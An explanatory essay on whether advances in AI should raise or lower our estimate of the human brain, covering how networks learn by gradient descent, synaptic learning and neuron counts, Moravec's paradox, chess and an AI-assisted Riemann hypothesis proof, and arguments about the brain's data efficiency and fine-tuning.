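# Whether AI progress should change how we view the human brain

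## The question, and how machines and brains learn

An artificial neural network is a computer program, loosely modelled on the brain, that improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples. These networks now do many things that only people could do until recently. They recognise objects in photographs, beat the best human players at chess and Go, and hold conversations. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) note in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that language models, the networks that work with text, also pass professional examinations, write and debug code, and solve open problems in mathematics, but that AI still cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes.

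People disagree about whether AI progress should change how we view the human brain. Some conclude that the brain is less remarkable than it seemed, since a program made of simple, repeated operations can match so much of what it does. Others are more impressed by the brain because such programs take so much care and data to build. It may also be that programs and brains are too different for one to be evidence about the other.

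The question has become harder to put aside. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that neural networks had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns, and that they could not, for reasons of principle, explain structured thinking. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) quotes the passage and concludes that this argument is no longer plausible. Rothschild is more cautious about what neural networks reveal about people, partly because nobody has a well-developed theory of how people learn.

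Any answer depends on some account of how machines and brains learn. The term "learning system" means anything, living or built, that improves its behaviour by adjusting itself to data.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that multiplies any signal crossing it. These numbers are the network's parameters, often called weights. They start at arbitrary values, and the network can do nothing useful until training adjusts them.

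The smallest possible network has one parameter, *w*. Suppose it predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometres, *x*, by *w*. The parameter starts at 2. The first example is a ride of 3 kilometres that cost 9 euros. The network predicts 2 × 3 = 6 euros, which is 3 euros too low.

To correct the parameter, the training program needs a measure of error, known as a loss function. A common choice is the square of the miss:

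loss = (*wx* − fare)² = (6 − 9)² = 9

Calculus then gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast it changes as *w* changes:

slope = 2*x*(*wx* − fare) = 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18

A negative slope means that raising *w* will lower the loss, so the program raises *w* by a small fraction of 18. If the fraction is 0.01, *w* goes from 2 to 2.18, the prediction goes from 6 to 6.54, and the loss falls from 9 to about 6.05. After many repetitions of this procedure, called gradient descent, *w* settles at 3, which fits the ride exactly.

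The fraction 0.01 is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training begins. If it were 0.2 instead, *w* would jump to 5.6 and the prediction to 16.8, which is further from the correct answer than the network's first prediction, and every later step would increase the error.

Real taxis also charge a flat fee for getting in. A network that can only multiply will never represent that fee, however many rides it is trained on. This limit comes from its architecture, the arrangement of units and connections. Adding a second parameter, *b*, for the fee removes the limit. Comparing machines with brains requires a wider sense of the word. A learner's "solution architecture" is everything fixed before learning that restricts which solutions it can find: its structure, its learning rule (the procedure for making adjustments) and its objective.

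The two-parameter network can still go wrong if its training data, the examples it learns from, are poor. Suppose every ride in the data is 3 kilometres long and costs 9 euros. A rate of 3 euros per kilometre with no fee fits perfectly, but so does a rate of 2 euros with a fee of 3. The first rule prices a 10-kilometre ride at 30 euros and the second at 23. Gradient descent, starting from a rate of 2 and no fee, ends up at a rate of 2.90 and a fee of 0.30 because that is the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Better data selection would solve the problem here, because a few rides of other lengths would be enough to distinguish between the rules. Data selection covers whatever determines which examples a learner sees, in what proportions and in what order.

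### From taxi fares to language models

Large networks learn by the same kind of step but have far more parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output and calculates the slope for every parameter at once, so that each gets its own correction. In the interview *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (Carroll, 2026), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Chandra Sripada says the leading language models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters.

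A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It rarely handles single letters, and Sripada uses this to explain why some models have failed to count the r's in "strawberry". The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text from an enormous collection and predicts the next token. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Sripada's example is a sentence about taking coffee with sugar and something else. Early in training the model might continue with "butter", but after enough corrections it continues with "cream". Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the token that actually comes next.

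A language model's connections are organized into distinct parts. Most models have an architecture called the transformer, which processes each token in its own column and uses components called attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Pretraining produces a system that continues text. To turn it into an assistant that answers questions, developers use fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, such as following instructions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, receives a reward or score, and adjusts so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Fine-tuning is different from being "finely tuned", a phrase some people apply to the brain, which means that most small changes to a design would make it perform clearly worse.

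Reward carries little information. A chess program that loses after sixty moves learns only that it lost, not which move was the mistake. Rothschild describes one solution, which is to train the program to predict how promising each position is, using its later estimates as the correct answers for its earlier ones. Learning from reward then also becomes largely a matter of reducing prediction errors. Rothschild thinks the most striking lesson of recent AI is that this one mechanism works across language, images and games, though only with elaborate architectures around it.

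A model's parameters usually stop changing when training ends. The model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but, as Zador and colleagues observe, most deployed systems do not keep learning from experience the way a physician learns from each patient.

### Neurons, synapses and a long childhood

The brain's signalling cells are neurons. A neuron receives signals mostly through branches called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Synapses vary in how strongly they affect the receiving cell, which is why people often compare them with the parameters of a network.

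The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, but that figure is less certain than its wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four men's brains and calculated that those data support an average from 73 to 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. Nobody knows how much of the gap is due to differences between the brains rather than the counting.

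Synapses are even harder to count. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, based on electron microscopy of samples from five young men's brains. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects other published estimates, including 100 trillion for the whole brain and 150 trillion for the neocortex alone. The neocortex cannot have more synapses than the whole brain, so these estimates are best read as rough magnitudes. If we take 100 to 150 trillion as a working figure, a language model with one trillion parameters has one parameter for every 100 to 150 synapses. This ratio does not show whether a synapse and a parameter do the same amount of work.

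Synapses change with use. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that bursts of electrical stimulation in a rabbit's brain left the stimulated connections stronger long afterwards. *Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024) reviews the fifty years of research that followed. Researchers found the effect in many brain regions and showed that it can last at least a year in rats. Synapses can also undergo the opposite change, a lasting weakening.

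Evidence that such changes matter for memory comes from experiments that alter synapses directly. *Neural ensembles* describes a 2014 experiment in which Roberto Malinow's group taught animals to fear the stimulation of a particular set of nerve fibres by pairing it with a shock. The researchers switched the fear memory off by weakening the synapses at the end of those fibres, then brought it back by strengthening them again. This and much other evidence indicates that changes in synaptic strength are the main known basis of learning in the brain.

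People also mature slowly, which is one of the traits that separate them from the other great apes, as Hawkes (2023) discusses in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*. The brain also matures later in humans than in chimpanzees. According to *Evolutionary game model of migraine based on the human brain hypersensitivity*, the activity of genes that help form synapses peaks before the age of one in chimpanzees and as late as five in humans. The insulation of nerve fibres finishes by about ten in chimpanzees but continues to about thirty in humans.

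Researchers disagree about why childhood became so long. One theory, which *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* attributes to Kaplan and colleagues, is that young humans need the years to learn to get difficult, high-calorie food. Hawkes instead draws on the finding that the length of development determines brain size across mammals. On that view, a large brain could be a result of growing slowly rather than the reason for it. Either way, humans do much of their learning while their brains are still developing and other people are providing them with food and protection.

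### What nobody yet knows

The largest gap is that we don't know the brain's learning rule. In an artificial network, gradient descent and backpropagation specify exactly how much each parameter changes and in which direction. The brain must also determine which of its trillions of synapses to change after a success or a failure, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, write that the brain's solution "remains unknown".

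The brain may learn partly through dopamine and similar chemicals, which reinforce successful actions but spread to large groups of neurons, reaching cells that hindered the action as well as those that helped. In MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Mark Harnett, whose laboratory ran the experiment by Francioni and colleagues, calls this form of learning workable but inefficient. Backpropagation is more efficient because it gives every parameter its own correction. Many neuroscientists doubted that the brain could produce such precise corrections.

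The experiment tested whether it can. For an ordinary skill, nobody knows which neurons should become more active and which less, so the researchers invented one where they did know. They connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain to a pattern on a screen. Activity in one group of these neurons turned the pattern towards a target that earned the mouse a reward, and activity in the other group turned it away. All six mice learned the task. As they learned, the dendrites of the two groups received opposite signals whenever the error grew or shrank. When the researchers blocked those signals, the mice learned less well.

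That is good evidence for corrections tailored to particular neurons, but it isn't yet evidence for backpropagation. The signals followed the change in the error, whereas in textbook backpropagation they would follow the error itself. The researchers also leave open how much the signals serve to change synapses and how much they are part of the brain's moment-to-moment activity.

The brain may not have a single learning rule. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports simulations of rat cortex in which synapses near the cell body needed dozens of precisely timed pairings to grow stronger, while distant ones could strengthen without the cell firing. If real neurons behave like this, different parts of the same cell learn in different ways.

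Researchers also don't know whether synapses are the only place where the brain stores what it learns. In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) accept that synaptic change has a strong causal link to learned behaviour, but consider it unproven that memories are stored in synaptic strengths alone. Researchers have restored fear memories in rodents after chemically reversing the synaptic strengthening that came with learning. Some flatworm memories appear to survive the loss and regrowth of the entire head. According to rival theories, lasting memories are stored in molecules inside the cell or in the pattern of wiring among a group of neurons. If either is right, counting synapses doesn't fully measure how much a brain can store.

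### Five things an "estimate of the brain" may concern

To think more or less of the brain could mean several things, and the same news about AI can push them in different directions.

The plainest way to view the brain is by its capability, meaning what it can do. Progress in AI barely changes this, since a person who could prove a theorem last year can still prove it after a machine has done so. It does change how rare an ability is, but rarity depends on what we compare the brain with. Only humans could once pass the bar exam, and now machines can too. Moving deftly through a cluttered, unpredictable world is still hard for machines, but insects can do it.

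Efficiency is how much data, time and energy the brain uses to get its results. One part of it, sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A machine's success can make the brain look better on this measure. If a program learns to translate as well as a professional, but only after reading far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, the skill becomes less rare and the human way of learning it looks more efficient than before.

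Another consideration is intricacy, or how complicated the brain's mechanism is. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares the argument about building brain-sized networks to an imagined one about engines and bird muscles before the first aeroplanes. The analogy helps separate intricacy from capability. Aeroplanes proved that flight does not require feathers, but birds remained as complicated as before. Similarly, a simple learning rule that works in a machine shows that the task does not require a complicated one, but whether the brain uses one anyway is a question for neuroscience.

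Worth differs from the other four because no measurement of them settles it. When a machine overtakes human beings, someone who values them for having the best minds has something to reconsider, but someone who values them because they can suffer or love one another does not.

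## The case for thinking less of the brain

The case for thinking less of the brain begins with an ability that people used to have to themselves, such as playing chess well, holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Call the ability X. The argument has three steps:

1. A machine made of simple parts, given enough data and computing power, has learned to do X.
2. So X takes less than we supposed.
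3. So the brain, which also does X, is less remarkable than we supposed.

The simplicity of a network's parts is weaker evidence than it seems that the whole network is simple. English novels are complex even though they all use the same 26 letters. Each connection in a network only multiplies, but a leading model has a vast number of connections, and training, rather than an engineer, set their values.

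A language model's training data is mostly text that people wrote, so human brains supplied one of the main ingredients. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that the systems then solving open mathematical problems were still mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature. If a machine can do something after learning from thousands of people who did it, that doesn't show the ability is easy to develop from scratch.

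This objection has become weaker. Physics World describes how a language model solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and that people had worked on for 60 years. They had all started from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability, but the model started elsewhere and reached a correct proof in less than a page. The model had still learned its mathematics from people, as every mathematician does.

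### What Descartes, Chomsky and Fodor supposed

Whether a human ability takes less than we supposed depends on what people had supposed. In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, Sripada (2026) discusses three thinkers who believed that some human abilities could not be explained mechanically.

Most scientists accept physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. Sripada argues that in practice they have combined it with "mysterianism", near-total bewilderment about how the mind's most important abilities work. The two are compatible because someone can be certain that a mechanism exists and have no idea what it is.

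René Descartes, a dualist, accepted in 1637 that a machine might utter words, even in response to something done to its body. But he argued that it could never vary its phrases to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can.

The linguist Noam Chomsky calls a similar ability the creative aspect of language use. A speaker picks a sentence that suits the situation from an unlimited number of grammatical ones, although the situation doesn't dictate which. Sripada borrows an example from a colleague, Rick Lewis. If you passed a clown juggling iPhones on your way to class, you would immediately have plenty to say about it, and no table of stored replies or short list of rules could plausibly explain how you chose your words. Chomsky has argued for decades that we understand this ability no better than Descartes did, and that science may never explain it.

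Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who taught Sripada, had the same doubts about general reasoning, which he called central cognition. Fodor thought that science could explain vision and hearing because each works largely on its own. Reasoning is different because anything a person knows may affect what they think next. A juror deciding whether a witness is lying might draw on a fact about train timetables or a memory of an uncle. Fodor concluded that scientists could not break reasoning into parts and study them separately. In the interview with Carroll, Sripada says that the record still supported Fodor's view when he died in 2017.

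Sripada believes that language models have changed this. They give fitting answers to almost anything people say and can reason about unfamiliar material. Researchers can also inspect them, disable parts of them, retrain them and compare them with one another. A working system gives researchers somewhere to start, though Sripada cautions that building something is not the same as understanding it, and that explaining how a language model talks would not by itself explain how people talk.

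AI progress counts more against Descartes than against Chomsky and Fodor. Descartes predicted what machines could never do, and he was wrong. Chomsky and Fodor made claims about what people could come to understand. A machine that can do something doesn't refute those claims until somebody explains how the machine does it, and researchers can so far explain only fragments of what happens inside a language model. Some linguists in Chomsky's tradition also deny that the models reproduce the creative ability at all.

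So the second step of the argument is right that fluent conversation requires nothing beyond mechanism, which is evidence against Descartes's view. Physicalists already believed this, but they now have reason to think the mechanism may be within reach.

Sripada suspects that even this would change how people see themselves. "Majesty and awe naturally attach to mystery", he writes, and it is unclear whether they can last once the mechanism is "laid bare". He thinks the resulting change in our self-understanding could be one of AI's largest effects.

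### ELIZA and the deflationary explanation

In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, the pseudonymous neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) agrees that AI may help to explain the mind but doubts that the explanation will disenchant us. Neuroskeptic bases this doubt on a distinction between two kinds of explanation. A deflationary explanation accounts for something by showing that it is simpler than it first appeared. A non-deflationary explanation also gives the mechanism, but the mechanism is as complicated as the thing it explains.

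Neuroskeptic's example of deflation is ELIZA, a psychotherapist chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. It mostly takes what the user types, changes a few words and returns it as a question. In a sample conversation in *What is an LLM?*, the user remarks that something is funny, and ELIZA asks what makes the user believe that it is funny. The program seems to be listening, but once you know how it works, only Weizenbaum's ingenuity is left to admire.

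According to Neuroskeptic, researchers who looked inside modern models have found about as much complexity as the models' behaviour suggests. For example, as Sripada describes it to Carroll, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, gave a model a line of verse about seeing a carrot and having to grab it. Before the model had written any of the next line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end that line. A program that only rearranged its input would not need to plan ahead in this way.

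*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two strategies that critics still use to argue against attributing minds to language models. One is to show that humanlike behaviour breaks down when circumstances change, as ELIZA's does within a few exchanges. The other is to explain what causes the behaviour without appealing to beliefs or understanding. The paper concludes that both strategies are powerful against the strongest claims for machine minds, but that neither conclusively refutes every such claim.

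The third step of the argument, from the machine to the brain, also assumes that the brain does X in the same way as the machine. If it doesn't, a simple mechanism in the machine doesn't show that the brain is simple, just as the workings of an aeroplane don't show that birds are simple. If it does, the brain's mechanism is about as complicated as a language model's, which gives little reason to think it is simple. Sripada thinks shared principles are more likely, and argues for them in a paper with Lewis.

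The argument is stronger if it is about where the brain's mechanism comes from. A trained language model is enormously complicated, but it came largely from training on one simple task, predicting the next token. Sripada points out to Carroll that Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* explained the mind as a set of specialised organs, each of which evolution had equipped with expertise in its own domain, and gave prediction no major role. Sripada now thinks that several features of human thought that scientists had considered innate are by-products of learning to predict. If so, evolution had less to specify in advance, though the adult mind is as complicated as ever. That would be a reason to think less of the brain's design, but not of its abilities.

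### Awe and the Riemann hypothesis

Neuroskeptic had planned to argue all this at length but dropped the plan because of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

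Neuroskeptic argues that something can inspire awe without being mysterious. Nobody thinks there is anything metaphysically mysterious about Claude, a computer program running on semiconductors, yet its achievement has filled leading mathematicians with "awe and anxiety". We could therefore explain the human mind and still be in awe of it.

The example proves less than this, because Sripada was worried about a mechanism that has been fully explained, and nobody has explained how Claude found the proof. Nobody has even read the whole proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians therefore know that there is a mechanism in Claude but are largely ignorant of it, just as Sripada's physicalists are largely ignorant of the brain's. An eclipse is a better example of awe without mystery.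 Astronomers can explain eclipses fully and predict them to the second, and people still cross continents to see one.

The proof is stronger evidence of how people now compare with AI. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects us to look back on the proof as the moment we realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental tasks. Alpöge guided the work, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

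Others deny that this displaces human mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it, and that 17 million lines of code don't allow this. Their objection may look like changing the standard after a machine has met it. *The Fourth Humiliation*, an essay that treats AI as the latest in a series of blows to human pride, lists tests that people have used to distinguish themselves from machines, and complains that they change the test every time a machine passes it.

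In this case, though, at least one mathematician had proposed moving the line beforehand. McBurnett quotes a summer 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao urged mathematicians to put less weight on being first to prove a result and more on digesting proofs, by explaining them and replacing the first argument found with the right one. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, compares mathematicians to people who have always been both telescope and astronomer, and who would still have astronomy to do if machines took over as the telescope. This is a good account of what mathematicians may do next, but it is less reassuring about how they rank against machines, which may also learn to explain proofs.

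### Moravec's paradox and what people were never good at

Chess, examinations and theorems are also an unrepresentative sample of what a brain does. In 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox: tasks that people find hard may be easy for machines, and vice versa. Pinker's version, which *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* dates to 1994, is that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

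Erdil (2024) compares two tasks in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at locating the cats until the 2010s.

The usual explanation is evolutionary. Perception and movement were refined over a very long period, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and thinly developed. If that is right, a machine that passes the bar exam has reproduced one of the brain's newer and cruder abilities, and the brain deserves admiration for abilities such as getting down a flight of stairs. Machines still have trouble with stairs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston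 Dynamics, whether their flagship humanoids could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Hurst said, "Not reliably," and Kuindersma did not think the problem was totally solved.

Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is a poor guide to any of this. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he objects that nobody has tested it, that the evolutionary explanation is dubious, and that the paradox really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. That selection alone could produce the pattern. Researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, or tasks that neither can do, such as forecasting the weather on a given day next year. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ. Fewer people also work on robotics than on other kinds of AI, so robots are clumsy partly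 because less effort has gone into them.

A related view is that AI's successes reveal what people were never good at. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) starts with arithmetic. To multiply two 1,000-digit numbers by hand, you multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other and then add up the million results. Each step is easy, but a person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes. A cheap smartphone can do more of these calculations in a second than a person could in a lifetime. People did not evolve to do this task, and they manage it only by using an enormous general-purpose brain to handle single digits.

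Newman suspects that much of what we admire in experts is closer to arithmetic than we thought. Computers usually overtake people at a task by finding a different way to do it, one that suits computers. Newman also sees no reason to think the human brain is the ultimate standard at any particular task, since evolution shaped it for purposes such as making simple tools and getting along in groups.

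The arithmetic example works because we can measure the difficulty of a sum by counting its steps, regardless of who does it. There is no such count for passing the bar exam or diagnosing an illness, so the view risks becoming circular. If the only evidence that people are bad at law is that a machine has passed the bar exam, then every future AI success will count as evidence of another human weakness, and no result could show that people were good at something that machines then learned to do better.

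### Rank and ability in chess

People who make this argument tend to confuse a fall in rank with a loss of ability. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, with two wins, one loss and three draws. If we take the match at face value, Kasparov fell from first to second because there was now a stronger player. His brain did not have to change for this to happen, and he could still play as well as he had the week before.

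People can get better at a skill even as their rank against machines falls. Newman describes Magnus Carlsen as arguably a greater champion than Kasparov, so the best human play may well have improved since 1997. Yet Stockfish, a free program that runs on a laptop, would easily beat Carlsen. Machines may even have helped human players improve, since players learned from them (Fortune, 2026).

Chess programs do give us reason to lower one estimate, namely how close the best human players come to perfect play. Before these programs existed, nobody could tell how much better than the best human it was possible to play, and people could believe that a world champion was nearly perfect. Stockfish plays far better than any champion, so anyone who admired Kasparov for being near the limit of the possible was mistaken even at the time.

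Even so, chess differs greatly from arithmetic. Deep Blue needed 480 specially designed chips to win narrowly. Newman takes this as a sign that the brain is reasonably good at the strategic patterns in chess and weaker at working through thousands of possible continuations. Modern versions of Stockfish play far better than people because they combine that kind of search with a neural network that evaluates positions. We learn more about a human ability from how far machines surpass it, and what that took, than from the fact that a machine won.

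### Competition and self-image

Neuroskeptic concludes that the real threat to our self-understanding is competition. We may no longer be the most intelligent beings in the universe, and that will be hard to accept. This is a worry about rank, and distinguishing rank from ability doesn't remove it, because people care about rank and often earn their living by it.

Sripada tells Carroll that he sometimes imagines his 12-year-old son, who is good at mathematics, as a mathematics professor. The boy is no worse at mathematics than he would have been in 1990, but Sripada asks himself why anyone would hire him when a free system has just solved three Erdős problems in two weeks.

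*What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that people got used to chess computers by changing how they saw themselves and what they had to contribute. Written about GPT-4, it predicted that language models would be harder to get used to. To make a similar adjustment, people would need a clear idea of what the models cannot do, but the models' performance had not levelled out enough to give them one, and it still hasn't.

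In the part of a June 2026 column that he reproduces in Marginal Revolution's *Are the AIs conscious?*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people see conscious intent where there is none, in storms and fortune-telling and above all in themselves. Most or all of our decisions, he writes, happen in parts of the brain that precede what we take to be the conscious choice. He adds, "tongue in cheek", that he is only conscious enough to avoid contradicting himself by denying that he is conscious. He doesn't think that AIs are conscious either, but he doesn't infer any of this from what machines can do. If Cowen is right, the conscious self deserves less credit for our decisions and the rest of the brain deserves more, so his argument isn't a direct case for thinking less of the brain as a whole.

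Sarah O'Connor, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, also reads Cowen's call to "downgrade our own sense of self" as a joke. She takes other people's comparisons more seriously. Sam Altman defended AI's energy use by saying that raising a person takes energy too, and the chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment. O'Connor thinks many of us have gone along with this way of talking. We wear gadgets to optimise ourselves, and when we are tired we say we need to recharge our batteries.

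She fears that people will lower their idea of the human level more than machines will rise to it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a similar concern in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* and gives a reason not to lower it. Seth argues that intelligence is mainly about doing things and consciousness is about being, so a machine's growing skill doesn't measure what it is like to be a person. This argument counters one reason for thinking less of ourselves because of AI's success, but it doesn't address how our skills compare with those of machines.

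O'Connor argues mostly that a low opinion of the brain could be bad for people. That opinion could still be correct, so we can't tell from her argument whether the brain is less remarkable than we thought. But she also points out that comparisons between people and machines often overstate what the machines can do. Employers may already see people as tiring more easily than robots, though many humanoid robots need to recharge after a few hours.

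## The argument that building learning systems should raise our estimate of the brain

People who accept everything that machines can now do may still come away thinking more of the brain, because of how much effort and data it took to build the machines. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have published parts of this argument, but apparently nobody has published the whole. Put together, it has five steps:

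1. A general learning rule is not enough to make a capable learning system. The results depend heavily on data selection and on the solution architecture.
2. Engineers find good settings for these only by long search.
3. The brain reaches comparable or wider competence from far less data.
4. So the brain's data selection and solution architecture must be unusually well set.
5. So we should think more of the brain than we did before anyone tried to build such systems.

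### Why engineers have to search

Gradient descent was not enough even for the small taxi-fare network, which also needed a second parameter and rides of different lengths. A large model can go wrong in many more ways. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Adam Marblestone, a former member of Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the main design choices are the learning algorithm, the starting values of the parameters, the loss function and the architecture, which includes hyperparameters such as the number of layers.

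According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers still match architectures and training methods to datasets largely by trial and error, and they have principled methods only for toy problems. They cannot describe precisely how the inductive biases of two architectures differ without running both and comparing the results.

Preparing the data takes at least as much work. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe an assembly line of engineers and data scientists who collect and curate different data for each component of a model and design a loss function or reward to go with it. They conclude that today's AI systems have "outsourced" learning to human experts. Children do much of this work themselves. A toddler with a new toy may handle it at random, copy another child or follow a parent's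 instructions. The toddler switches between these without an engineer's help.

In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview from late 2025, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever says that developers didn't have to choose data for pretraining because they used everything. Reinforcement learning requires them to choose tasks, and Sutskever suspects that they inadvertently choose ones resembling the tests on which they want the model to score well. He compares the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did well after only 100 hours.

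Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes how narrow the chosen data can be. Companies that supply training data advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. Patel writes that teaching a model each such skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce sample answers and write the rules for grading them.

These accounts make a good case for the first premise, and for the second as a description of how engineers work today. They don't show that the search is long because good settings are rare. Dupoux and colleagues hold children up as a model because they want to build machines that learn without so much help, not because they want to raise anyone's opinion of the brain.

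### From less data to a better-set brain

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* draws a similar contrast with a toddler learning to speak and a squirrel learning to navigate by sight. This contrast is the argument's third premise. The article explains it with the fourth, that animals need so little data because 500 million years of evolution have given them a genome that directs the growth of circuits that already work.

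The genome cannot contain a finished brain, however. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, whereas the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution probably found something like the right hyperparameters and loss functions, and left the equivalent of the parameters for each person to learn. Under the fourth premise, the brain gets credit for what evolution found, because that is in place before learning starts.

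AI developers like mathematically simple loss functions, such as the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone's "personal hunch" is that evolution instead built a complicated system, with many loss functions for different parts of the brain, switched on at different stages of development. Together they would work as a curriculum.

Marblestone uses a theory by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes to explain how something built in could guide learning about things that evolution never encountered. An evolutionarily old part of the brain has its own crude visual system, which makes you flinch when something small and dark skitters towards you. Another part learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. This predictor can use everything you know about the world, so it also responds when a friend says that there is a spider on your back. In this way, a crude signal can train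 a far more sophisticated response. Marblestone calls this work "very speculative", so it does more to show how the fourth premise could be true than to show that it is true.

Sutskever agrees that people learn better than machines, but he doubts that a complicated evolved starting point is the main reason. Evolution may have given us a great head start in seeing and moving, but it had no time to prepare us for mathematics or programming, and people learn those quickly and reliably too. Sutskever infers that people may have "better machine learning, period". If he is right, the fourth premise still holds, because the learning rule is part of the solution architecture. But we would be admiring the brain for one excellent general method rather than for many specialised settings.

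Researchers also disagree about how much of a head start a child has over a machine in learning language. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) argues that evolution gives a child the ability to acquire a language, while a language model starts with only generic preferences unrelated to what a language can be. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) maintains that language models do have inductive biases that fit the structure of language. It cites experiments in which models learned English more easily than every "impossible" variant tested. If an ordinary network is already biased towards language-like patterns, a child's similar bias is weaker evidence that evolution set up the brain unusually well. But the network's biases also give researchers new candidates for what might be innate in people.

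### What "finely tuned" means

It is tempting to restate the fourth premise by saying that the brain is finely tuned, meaning that most small changes to its design would make it clearly worse at a given task. Before applying this definition, we have to decide how to measure performance, which features may change, how large a small change can be, and how big a drop counts as clearly worse. If *P*(*d*) is the performance of a design *d*, and *δ* is the smallest drop that counts, then *d* is finely tuned when more than half of the small changes to it produce a design *d*′ for which

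*P*(*d*′) < *P*(*d*) − *δ*

A mechanical watch passes this test if the task is keeping time and the features are those of its movement. If the hairspring is made 1 per cent stiffer, the watch gains about seven minutes a day. The watch would fail if we counted mostly features like the strap, which can change by 1 per cent without affecting the time.

Whether a bird's wing is good enough depends on the task. Many birds replace their flight feathers a few at a time and keep flying throughout, so losing one feather does little harm to their ability to fly. The loss may matter much more to a bird that has to cross an ocean on stored fat.

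A recipe for stew fails. Ten per cent more carrots or salt will hardly affect the taste.

A trained network can be finely tuned in some respects and not in others. The taxi-fare network learned with a step size of 0.01, but any step size below about 0.11 would eventually have led it to the right answer, so that hyperparameter was not finely tuned. The rate it learned, 3 euros per kilometre, has to be more precise, because raising it by 10 per cent makes every fare 10 per cent too high. By contrast, according to the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a large network like GPT-3 has so many surplus parameters that engineers can shrink it by orders of magnitude. Most of its parameters are therefore unlikely to be finely tuned individually.

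Something can be finely tuned without being optimal. A mechanical watch is finely tuned, but a cheap quartz watch keeps better time. Efficiency is about how little a thing uses, and an efficient thing need not be finely tuned. A bicycle is very efficient and still works if you raise the saddle a centimetre. A finely tuned thing can also be simple. A tuning fork is a single piece of metal, and filing a little off one prong puts it out of tune. Natural selection can produce the same sensitivity without a designer. Fine-tuning a network may or may not leave it finely tuned.

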